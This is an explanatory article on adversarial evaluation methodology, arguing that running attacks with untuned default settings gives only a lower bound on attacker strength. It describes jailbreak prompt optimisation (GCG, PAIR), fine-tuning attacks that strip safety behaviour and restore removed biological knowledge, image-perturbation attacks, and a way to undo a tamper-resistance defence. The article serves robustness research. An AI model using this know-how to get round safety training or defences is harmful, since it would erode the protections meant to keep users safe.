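# Attacking every target with the same default settings: what an untuned attack shows about attacker strength

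## Attack settings, default values and what "pessimistic" means here

In an adversarial evaluation, researchers deliberately attack an AI model to find out how it behaves when somebody is trying to make it fail. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, which measures performance on typical inputs, it looks for the bad cases. The result therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and researchers have to decide what sort of attacker to imitate. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), whose examples are mostly spam filters and malware detectors, describes an attacker by their goal, what they know about the system and what they can change. The attack then becomes an optimisation problem, which is to find the most effective thing this attacker could do. Evaluators often don't complete that search. They take an attack that somebody else wrote and run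 it with the same numerical settings it came with against every model on their list.

### Three kinds of attack

In an altered-image attack, the attacker changes a picture's pixels slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels a picture it previously recognised. Researchers first tried this on classifiers, but it also works on current models that read both pictures and text. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports success in at least 91% of attempts on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at every setting in one sweep, and in 58% to 80% of attempts on GPT-6 Luna, depending on the setting.

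Optimised prompts are attacks on language models. The best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), appends a string of tokens (word fragments) to a request and keeps swapping them for others that make the model more likely to comply. Other methods have a second language model rewrite the request until it works. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox of twelve such attacks, points out that text has no obvious equivalent of the limit on pixel changes that gives every image attack the same natural budget. Researchers therefore end up comparing prompt attacks that used very different amounts of computing, time or queries.

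The third kind, tampering, changes the model itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its weights or internal activations. Anyone can tamper with an open-weight model, since its parameters are free to download and change. The most important form below is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, here on examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Che and colleagues tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge, and found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo them.

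### What the results are measured in

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026), for example, counts successes over 200 goals per model. Studies of image classifiers more often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

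Counting successes can be misleading with language models, because a model may agree to help and then write nonsense. The StrongREJECT score is designed to catch this. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model answers 60 harmful requests in six categories. A second language model records whether the first refused and grades each answer on five-point scales for how specific and how convincing it is. The combined score runs from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for a maximally useful one.

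All these figures are noisier than they look. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58% for the true rate. They also ran GCG against one Llama model several times, changing only implementation details such as numerical precision and the template that formats the conversation. Among the reasonable set-ups that included a system message, success varied between 71% and 85%. A difference of a few points between two ways of running an attack may therefore be noise.

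### The learning rate as an example

A hyperparameter is a setting someone chooses before training or optimisation starts, and an attack configuration is a complete set of hyperparameter values for an attack. For example, one of the image attacks in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses a perturbation size of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.01, at most 100 iterations and a batch size of 8,192.

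The learning rate is the easiest of these settings to understand and often has the largest effect. Each training step updates the model's parameters θ by the rule θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error that training tries to reduce, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. If η is very small, the parameters hardly change and the model goes on refusing, while a very large η makes each step overshoot and wrecks what the model had learned before.

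In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on example answers to harmful questions, each at three learning rates. The table gives results for two of the models. "Unsafe answers" is the share of replies to StrongREJECT's questions that a classifier judged unsafe, so it is a success rate and not a StrongREJECT score. GSM8K tests school mathematics and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge. The last column gives accuracy on questions that need specialist knowledge and come with a malicious purpose.

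| Model | Learning rate | Unsafe answers (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Specialist harmful questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no attack | 5.8 | 89.4 | 57.2 | 15.0 |
| | 0.000001 | 30.0 | 87.6 | 57.1 | 30.4 |
| | 0.00001 | 65.5 | 33.2 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| | 0.00005 | 68.1 | 49.4 | 45.8 | 11.8 |
| Ministral-8B | no attack | 20.1 | 73.0 | 42.6 | 14.6 |
| | 0.000001 | 69.0 | 74.2 | 38.6 | 29.8 |
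| | 0.00001 | 64.9 | 70.4 | 35.8 | 24.2 |
| | 0.00002 | 70.9 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 25.2 |

At the lowest rate, Qwen keeps its abilities and still answers most of the questions safely. At the highest rate, it answers two thirds of them unsafely, but it does worse on the specialist questions than the unattacked model. Ministral collapsed completely at 0.00005, so its top rate in the table is lower.

The same settings also don't put the two models under equal strain. An evaluator who used only a rate of 0.000001 would have reported that Ministral gives unsafe answers more than twice as often as Qwen, but at the highest rates the two are almost level.

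A broken model is of little use to an attacker, so many researchers add a utility constraint, which requires the attacked model to keep most of its ordinary ability. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) includes this constraint in the attacker's goal, so a model that produces harmful text but has lost its fluency or usefulness does not count as a success. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of tampering attacks, discards any run in which the model loses more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro accuracy. That rule excludes the two attacks with the higher rates of unsafe answers against Qwen, because the model lost 13% and 20%, and leaves the attack that got 30% unsafe answers as the strongest of the three.

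Feng and colleagues had a better attack that used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives scores for its own answers instead of examples to copy. The attack brought Qwen to 78.6% unsafe answers, with MMLU-Pro still at 57.1. Its learning rate was the default in their training library.

### Default, fixed and tuned configurations

A default configuration is the set of values that come with a library, an API or the paper that introduced an attack. Some researchers use defaults for realism, because they think ordinary users leave them unchanged. *Watch your steps* (2025) imitates a user who fine-tunes a downloaded model, so it stays close to the defaults of the Hugging Face Trainer, a widely used training library, with a learning rate of 0.00005. Defaults are chosen to suit the uses their makers had in mind, and they can differ widely. That learning rate is fifty times the default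 that Feng and colleagues took from their reinforcement-learning library, and their Ministral model collapsed during ordinary fine-tuning at the higher rate.

Default settings usually come from tuning. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) tests combinations of three hyperparameters for a new image attack on a single defence and recommends the best combination for general use. Settings tuned for one task may not suit another. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) needed results for an older attack, Bandits, on the task of forcing one particular wrong label, but the published settings were for forcing any wrong label. A search over 20 combinations of two hyperparameters selected values 10 and 100 times smaller than the published ones.

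An untuned attack is one that nobody has adjusted to the target under test, though somebody may well have adjusted it to a different target earlier. A fixed configuration stays the same for every target, whether it is the default or a choice the evaluators made once at the start. Per-target tuning means searching for the configuration that works best against one model or defence, usually through a hyperparameter sweep, which runs the attack many times with different configurations and compares the results. Each run is a trial, and TamperBench allows 40 trials for each pairing of a model with an attack. The tuning gap is the difference, on a given target, between what the default configuration achieves and what the best configuration achieves within the budget and any utility constraint.

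### Why evaluators fix one configuration

One reason to leave an attack untuned is the compute that tuning takes. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes through the target model for each harmful prompt when GCG runs at its default settings, and a sweep of 40 trials would multiply that by 40.

Papers tend to justify using the same settings on comparability grounds, since if every target faces the same attack, differences in the results should come from the targets. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) collects the settings of earlier fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models and can compare them only roughly, because models, data, batch sizes and hyperparameters all vary from paper to paper. Murphy and colleagues kept the make-up of their training data the same across models "for consistency". For the same reason, *One Leak Away* (2025), a study of attacks that carry over from a public model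 to private versions of it, prepared all its main targets with one learning rate and one pass through the data. It then varied both and found that the attack worked about as well as before. That check is what justifies using the same settings for every target, and the Qwen and Ministral figures show what can happen without it. Defaults can also distort comparisons between attacks. Beyer and colleagues note that GCG looks inefficient compared with other attacks largely because its default number of steps is so high, although it already succeeds fairly often with far fewer.

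Default settings are also easy to report and easy for other groups to reproduce. The alternative is to keep careful records, which the AdversariaLLM toolbox automates. It saves every hyperparameter of a run and the exact tokens the model received, because some templates insert the current date and so change the input from one day to the next.

Finally, a fixed configuration protects researchers against the charge of having picked the best result. The suspicion has some basis. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) re-examines AmI, a published method for detecting altered images. With one hyperparameter at its default of 60, accuracy on two versions of a test was 0.19 and 0.40, far from the published figures. Setting it to 8 reproduced those figures exactly, and the re-examination concludes that tuning had produced them. Sweeps of attacks raise a similar doubt,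 since the best of 40 noisy trials will tend to look better than it is. Researchers can address this doubt and still tune by separating the data used for each step. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) selects all its hyperparameters on one portion of the data and tests on another. The fear of cherry-picking is therefore the weakest of the four reasons for leaving an attack untuned, and cost is probably the strongest.

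### Two opposite uses of "pessimistic"

In computer security, a pessimistic evaluation assumes a strong attacker. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* calls it "potentially too pessimistic" to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, but defends the assumption as a way to find out how badly the classifier could do. The practice goes back to Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies that principle to machine learning, saying that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Che and colleagues borrow a similar rule from engineering, that testers should subject a safety-critical system to stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet in use.

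A current example is the threat model in *INSEP*, where Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against a form of tampering that edits a model's weights directly. Their attacker has the weights, unlimited computing time and a free choice of where and how hard to edit. They score each defence against "the attacker's strongest coherent configuration". The word "coherent" adds a utility constraint, without which a model reduced to gibberish would count as safe.

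An evaluator who runs an untuned attack is instead pessimistic about the attacker, who is assumed to use the default settings and never search for better ones. From the defender's side, this assumption is optimistic. "Pessimistic" is a convenient label here, not an established term, and papers that make the assumption tend to mention it in passing among the experimental details. For example, *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which compares multi-turn attacks on a model, lists one of the rival attacks as "evaluated without additional tuning".

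The two assumptions also lead to opposite errors. Assuming an all-knowing attacker can make a defence look worse than it would prove in practice, while the success of an untuned attack is at most a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) models network defence as a game and finds that a defender who prepares for the worst case can do worse than one who prepares for the most likely case. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) illustrates the risk of underestimating attackers in model stealing, where an attacker trains a copy of a model from its answers. With tuning at every step and better-chosen queries, an attack using 10,000 queries did about as well as earlier attacks using millions. Tuning was only part of the change, so it cannot account for the whole improvement. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably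 Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of settings. It examines defences that prepare a model in advance to resist harmful training, and some of its attacks change the attacker's learning rate but not the training data. It concludes that testing only the configuration the defenders prepared for can overstate the protection that remains.

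## What an untuned attack can and cannot prove

The claim that an untuned attack gives a lower bound follows from the definition of a maximum. Let A(c, m) be the success rate of attack configuration c on target m. The attacker's access and budget allow some set of configurations, and the worst-case attacker picks the best one in it. Their success rate is

A*(m) = the maximum of A(c, m) over all allowed c.

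The default configuration is a member of that set, and no member can exceed the maximum, so

A(default, m) ≤ A*(m).

An untuned attack can show that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. If the default attack succeeds 60% of the time, the worst-case attacker succeeds at least that often, so the model is vulnerable whatever a sweep would have found. A default success rate of 5% shows only that the worst-case attacker's rate is somewhere between 5% and 100%. The tuning gap is the difference between the default and worst-case rates, and one default run is not enough to estimate it.

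Running the defaults is therefore cautious if researchers are presenting an attack, because the attack works at least as well as they report, and perhaps much better. If they are presenting a defence, the defaults can make it look stronger than it is, because the results leave out every success that a better configuration would have found. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that an image classifier's high accuracy under attack may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that readers can't tell which from the score alone.

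Both kinds of claim can appear in a single result. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The first figure establishes that the undefended model is vulnerable, and the second that those attacks, as run, mostly failed against the defence.

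### Defences that resisted only weak attacks

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind give this problem a formal definition and then measure it. They start from the adversarial risk of a classifier, which is its average loss when the attacker finds the worst permitted change to every image:

L(θ) = E[ max ℓ(m(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x.

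Here θ stands for the parameters of the classifier m, x is an image, y is its correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is. Nobody can compute L exactly for a realistic network, since that would mean searching every permitted change. Researchers instead run some particular attack f, which returns one altered image f(x), and they report

L̂(θ, f) = E[ ℓ(m(f(x)), y) ].

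The attack can at best find the worst image, so L̂ is never larger than L. Uesato and colleagues call the difference, L − L̂, the model's obscurity to that attack. A model with high obscurity has many weak points that the attack fails to find. Obscurity is similar to the tuning gap but broader, because it compares an attack with every possible change to the image and not just with the attack's other configurations, so a perfect sweep of those configurations could still leave some obscurity.

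They then repeated the evaluations of five published defences and ran a new attack on each. The CIFAR-10 dataset contains very small images, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under original attack (%) | Accuracy under new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (moves images back towards the training data) | CIFAR-10 | 75 | 10 or less |
| Adversarial training (trains on altered images) | CIFAR-10 | 47 | 51 |
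| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36 | 1 or less |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75 | 0 |

The denoiser, a network that cleans images before they reach the classifier, had won a competition against more than 100 attackers who knew nothing about it. Its developers had also tested it with images optimised to fool the classifier alone, to see whether they would also fool the two together. When Uesato and colleagues optimised the images against both the denoiser and the classifier, accuracy fell from 75% to zero.

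Adversarial training is the exception. The new attack did slightly worse than the old one, and it found errors the old one missed on only 0.2% of images. A weak-looking attack result can therefore be close to the truth, but there was no reason to think so until a second, different attack was run. PixelDefend and adversarial training faced the same images and the same ε, and PixelDefend led 75 to 47 under the original attacks.

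These researchers mostly changed the method of attack, not just its settings. Their figures show how large the gap can get, but not how much of it a hyperparameter sweep would have closed.

### When a ranking reverses

PixelDefend lost its lead because its gap was much larger than that of adversarial training. The same thing can happen when an evaluator ranks models with one fixed configuration. Take two hypothetical models, X and Y:

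| Model | Default attack | Tuned attack | Tuning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Both default scores are valid lower bounds, but two lower bounds don't establish which true value is higher. X is the weaker model by 0.20 against an attacker who tunes, even though it looks twice as safe as Y with the defaults.

Writing G(m) for the tuning gap shows what a ranking needs:

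A*(X) − A*(Y) = [A(default, X) − A(default, Y)] + [G(X) − G(Y)].

In the example, this is −0.30 + 0.50 = 0.20. The sign stays the same if the tuning gaps differ by less than the default scores do. It also stays the same if the model that was already easier to attack has the larger gap, because tuning then increases the difference between the scores.

In Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning results, tuning the attack nearly reverses the ranking of Qwen and Ministral. With the lowest learning rate as the default, and ignoring damage to the models' abilities, the tuning gap is 38.1 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Ministral. Ministral's lead therefore shrinks from 39.0 points at the default to 2.8 after tuning.

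An untuned attack can rank two defences correctly and still give the wrong verdict on whether one of them holds. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been treated in various ways to remove dangerous biological knowledge. They counted the training steps until a model again scored 60% on a test of that knowledge. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a model treated with a method called ELM reached 60% in 120 steps, while one treated with GradDiff had reached only 44% after 510. At 0.00003, the ELM model needed 20 steps and the GradDiff model 50. An evaluator who tested only the lower rate would have reported that ELM failed and GradDiff held. None of the ten earlier defences in the comparison withstood the whole range of rates.

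A fixed configuration thus supports a ranking only if the evaluator has some reason to think that the models' tuning gaps are similar. A model's tuning gap can't exceed one minus its default score, so the models that look safest could have the largest gaps. An evaluator with money for a few sweeps should spend it on those models.

Perturbation size can also change how defences rank. Scionis and colleagues varied ε for a well-known set of image attacks and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under one way of measuring perturbation size. A larger ε gives the attacker more freedom, so varying it isn't tuning in the strict sense, but a ranking at one ε may not hold at another.

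### One configuration for all targets or one for each

An evaluator might compromise by finding the single configuration that works best on average and using it on every target. *Tunability* (Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl, 2018) covers the equivalent problem in ordinary machine learning. It defines the best configuration for each dataset, the best default across all datasets, and the difference in performance between the two on each dataset, which measures how much tuning matters. The same reasoning applies to attacks, although an attacker maximises success rather than minimising prediction error.

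For any configuration c and any target m, A(c, m) ≤ A*(m). Averaging both sides over M targets gives

(1/M) Σ A(c, m) ≤ (1/M) Σ A*(m).

This is true of every c, including the best one. A single configuration can match per-target tuning only if it is the best choice on every target. Suppose one configuration scores 0.80 and 0.30 on two models, and another scores 0.40 and 0.70. Each averages 0.55. Using the better one on each model averages 0.75.

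The defaults that come with software may be worse still. Probst and colleagues note that developers often set them by rules of thumb, whereas their own "optimal default" comes from many experiments. The average tuning gap is therefore the difference between the shipped default and the best common configuration, plus the difference between that configuration and the best one for each target. One shared sweep can remove the first difference while keeping the settings the same for every target, which gives evaluators the comparability they say they want. Only the second difference requires tuning for each target separately.

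A tuned score is also a lower bound, since no finite search is guaranteed to find the maximum. In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) compared defaults with tuning on 59 datasets and found cases where the default beat a search with a limited number of iterations. An easy precaution is to include the default among the trials, so the selected settings can't score below it on the data used to select them.

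The averaging argument also applies to individual inputs. Scionis and colleagues take a pool of attacks and keep, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of them found. The result is at least as strong as the best single attack in the pool, because different attacks succeed on different images, but it is still only the worst case among the attacks in that pool.

### What the bound requires

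The inequality relates true success rates, and evaluators have only measured ones. The measured score is a trustworthy lower bound under a few conditions.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded has to be valid. Suppose the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate), and it wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes (the false positive rate). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the expected score is then

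TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When the judge misses successful attacks, the score falls, so the bound is looser but still true. False alarms can make the bound false. If α is zero and the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, the attack scores 0.10 against a model that never gave a harmful answer. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 0.50 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60 because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on them. They also cite an actual case, a study in which two judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. They recommend checking the judge separately on each target. This matters a lot for untuned attacks, because identical settings can give the false impression that everything else is equal too.

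The requests also have to be harmful, because a model that answers a harmless question has not failed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts and found that it included questions such as how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Of ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine.

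If the default violates the utility constraint, it is outside the allowed set. A(default, m) may then be larger than A*(m), so the inequality no longer applies. For example, TamperBench's 10% limit rules out the middle learning rate in Feng and colleagues' sweep of Qwen. If an evaluator had used that rate as the default, the reported "lower bound" would have been 65.5%, more than twice the best permitted result of 30.0%.

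The evaluator must also fix the configuration before seeing how it performs on the target. Someone who tries five settings and reports only the best has run a small sweep without disclosing it. Published defaults normally meet this requirement, unless they were chosen using the same model and prompts.

The number of attempts is part of the configuration. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison on a Llama 2 model in which Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG produced a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Both scores can be valid lower bounds for an attacker who can ask 392 times, but they are very weak evidence of which attack is better.

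The score needs a confidence interval because a fixed attack can score high by chance. Beyer and colleagues' 75 successes on 150 prompts support claiming only that the worst-case attacker succeeds at least 42% of the time, not 50%.

### The opposite error: the best of 40 trials

Tuning removes one bias but introduces another. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 configurations that all have a true success rate of 0.50. With about 100 prompts each, the measured scores have a standard error of 0.05. Some will exceed 0.50 by chance, and the evaluator reports the highest, which overstates the true rate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, from Jensen's inequality: the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values.

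The upward bias from picking the best trial depends on the number of trials. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution as 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. For K = 40 it is about 2.16. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per trial, the bias is roughly 2.16 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the best of 40 equal trials with a true value of 0.50 will score about 0.61 on average. Comparing that score with a single default run at 0.50 would suggest a tuning gap of 0.11 where there is none.

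If the configurations differ in their true success rates, part of the winner's lead is real, and Hu and Tang give a formula for how much. When those rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, equal to the measurement error, the winner of 40 trials looks about 0.15 better than the average trial, and half of that lead is luck.

These figures assume that the trials' errors are independent, which usually makes them too high. If all 40 trials use the same prompts and those prompts happen to be easy, every score rises together and the choice of winner is unaffected. Only errors that differ between trials can affect which one wins. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the inflation from reporting the best score in their own software, which searched through about 40 prediction models per dataset and selected the best by its score on the test data. A standard approximation that ignores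 the shared data predicted an inflation of 1.30 percentage points, but the measured inflation was at most 0.27. So 0.11 is best read as an upper limit for a sweep of this size and precision.

The bias can still be large when the test set is small and the search reuses it many times. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping whichever version scored better. The final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

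Scoring the winner on separate data removes this bias on average. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 questions not used in the selection were enough, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. When there is no fresh data, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a statistical correction that allows for trials with related errors. For tampering attacks, only luck with the test prompts needs to be removed, because an attacker who trains 40 models and happens to get an unusually compliant one can keep it.

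A small development set may reveal little about how settings affect an attack's strength. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a small model that replaces a few words in a prompt so that the target misjudges it or gives an unsafe answer. They measure the target's accuracy after the attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack. They tested 99 configurations on 50 development prompts, covering three reward formulas, eleven weightings and three limits on the number of edits. The scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.035. The standard error of a single score near 0.71 on 50 prompts is about 0.064, so sampling noise alone could account for the whole spread.

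Four saved versions of the attacker tied at 0.68 on the development prompts but scored from 0.02 to 0.22 in evaluation, so a sweep that relied on the development scores could have ended up with any of them. In another case, training worsened the development score from 0.66 to 0.72 but improved the evaluation score from 0.49 to 0.46. Chen and colleagues chose a simple configuration and did not claim it was the best, so their result is another lower bound on attacker strength.

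### Limits on attackers from the other side

No number of failed attacks can produce an upper limit on A*. For that, somebody has to prove that no attack of a given kind can succeed. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set out the relation for a single image:

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified bound.

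Interval bound propagation is one way to get the certified bound. It replaces each pixel value with the whole range the attacker may choose from, then works out, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce. The final ranges contain every output that any permitted change could cause. If the lowest score in the correct label's range is above the highest score in every other label's range, no permitted change can alter the answer, whatever settings the attacker uses. However, the ranges grow wider at each layer and often end up far wider than the outputs that could occur, so many images fail to get a certificate even though no attack can change how they are classified. Computing the exact worst case instead is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

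A certificate is a much stronger claim than a high robust accuracy. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy under attack does not describe the inputs that are easiest to attack, while one valid counterexample inside the certified range refutes a certificate. But certificates cover few inputs. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports raising certified accuracy from 5.4% to 24.8% on ImageNet for changes up to a total size of 2.0, and from 8.5% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10. About three quarters of the ImageNet pictures still have no guarantee at that size. The guarantee also applies to the total change over all pixels, and is weak against attacks that instead limit the largest change to any one pixel.

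Guarantees for language models are even narrower. SmoothLLM, a defence against optimised prompts, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that attack success declined gradually and did not drop to zero. Their replacement certificate assumes only that the attack fails most of the time after k changes. In their worked example for Llama 2, changing six characters and using ten copies of the prompt gives a 95% chance of stopping an attack.

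The figure of six comes from a curve fitted to the measured success of GCG, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR, an attack that rewrites prompts in ordinary language, would need a higher number. Their upper limit therefore depends on the strength of the attacks they ran, and a better-tuned attack could invalidate it. The limit also assumes that the attacker can't adapt to the random changes. The guarantee from Cheng and colleagues covers only versions of a prompt within a fixed number of edits, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

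For tampering, Rosati and colleagues observe that no earlier method of making a model resist harmful training had a theoretical guarantee. Their method guarantees a limit on the speed of training. They multiply certain components of the model's weight matrices by a large number and insert extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model behaves as before, but its loss curves so steeply that an ordinary learning rate overshoots. With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to restore the dangerous biological knowledge failed at all five learning rates they tried.

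They then prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. Splitting each altered layer into k layers reduces the multiplier to its kth root, so with k = 4 a multiplier of 10,000 becomes 10, though the model grows in proportion to k. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down. In this case, an exhaustive sweep of learning rates would have produced a success rate of zero, but a knowledgeable opponent could have succeeded with a different attack.

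## Image classifiers: library defaults compared with tuned attacks

Researchers first measured the gap between default and tuned attacks on image classifiers. By 2019 they had proposed about two hundred defences against altered images, and fewer than a handful had won wide acceptance. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) wrote that standard attacks miss a model's weak points because of badly chosen hyperparameters, too few steps, and defences that hide the gradient. They then measured how much the hyperparameters matter.

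### How a gradient attack works

The most common attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's loss. PGD starts from a random point close to the original image and repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Proj( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) ).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and y is its correct label. The sign function moves every pixel up or down by the same amount α, the step size. Proj then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. On CIFAR-10 the usual ε is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. A restart repeats the process from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run changes the predicted label.

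*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical fixed configuration of 20 steps, a step size of ε/4 and three restarts. Twenty steps of that size can move a pixel by 5ε, and the permitted range is only 2ε wide, so the attack can reach all of it. With a step size of ε/100, the same 20 steps move a pixel by at most 0.2ε, and most of the range stays out of reach. With a step size of 2ε, every step moves the pixel to one end of the range. Either way, the attack fails on images it could have changed successfully, and the evaluator counts them as evidence of robustness.

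Durgule sensibly checked that the loss had levelled off before the twentieth step, but this check isn't enough. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes and found that the loss tended to level off below the value a better attack reached.

The choice of loss function can weaken an attack even more. Most attacks use cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label. When that probability is almost 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and no step size can help. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 79.7% under a cross-entropy attack. An attack using a loss based on ratios between the model's scores reduced its accuracy to 41.2%. They also found that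 dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made ordinary PGD much more effective.

### What Brendel and colleagues measured

Brendel and colleagues introduced a new attack and heavily tuned the competing attacks to make the comparison fair. They tested six models, five of them defended, and used 1,000 images for each evaluation. They ran every attack five times per image, at up to 96 hyperparameter settings.

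The most heavily tuned competing attack was C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, by increasing a loss while penalizing the size of the change. The new attack starts from a different image that the model already gives another label, finds the boundary between the two labels, and follows that boundary back towards the original image. Its only hyperparameter is the maximum step length.

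For the measurement itself, they took the best result on each image over eight hyperparameter values and five repetitions, and then removed options:

- With one value instead of eight, the new attack lost only 4% of its performance, and so did PGD and C&W.
- With one value and one repetition, the loss was roughly 15% to 19% for all of them.
- When one value had to serve all the models, C&W lost a further 16% and the new attack lost nothing more.

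The 4% is small because the remaining value was still a good one for that model. The 16% is what C&W loses when it isn't tuned for each target, even if the shared value is sensible. A bad value reduces its performance far more. Moving C&W's learning rate a factor of ten from its best value cut its performance by almost half, and larger errors stopped it from working. The new attack lost less than 15% when its step length was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

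The difference probably comes from what the hyperparameters control. A maximum step length is a distance between images, so it means the same thing on every model. C&W balances the size of the change against its effect on the model's scores, and the right balance depends on how steeply those scores rise. Brendel and colleagues add that C&W passes through regions far from the decision boundary, where a defence may have made the gradient useless, while their own attack stays close to it.

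Tuning C&W did not make it as strong as the new attack. On an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, C&W needed a median change of 3.24 even with its best settings, while the new attack needed 1.15. An evaluator who had tuned C&W thoroughly would still have reported that the model could withstand changes almost three times as large as it could.

### AutoAttack: a fixed suite that adjusts its own step size

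Croce and Hein's version of PGD, called Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size automatically, so the evaluator only has to choose the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at set points, such as after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70 in a 100-step run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, the step size halves and the attack resumes from the best point so far. The step size also halves if it stayed the same at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. The large early steps explore the permitted range, and the smaller later ones refine the result.

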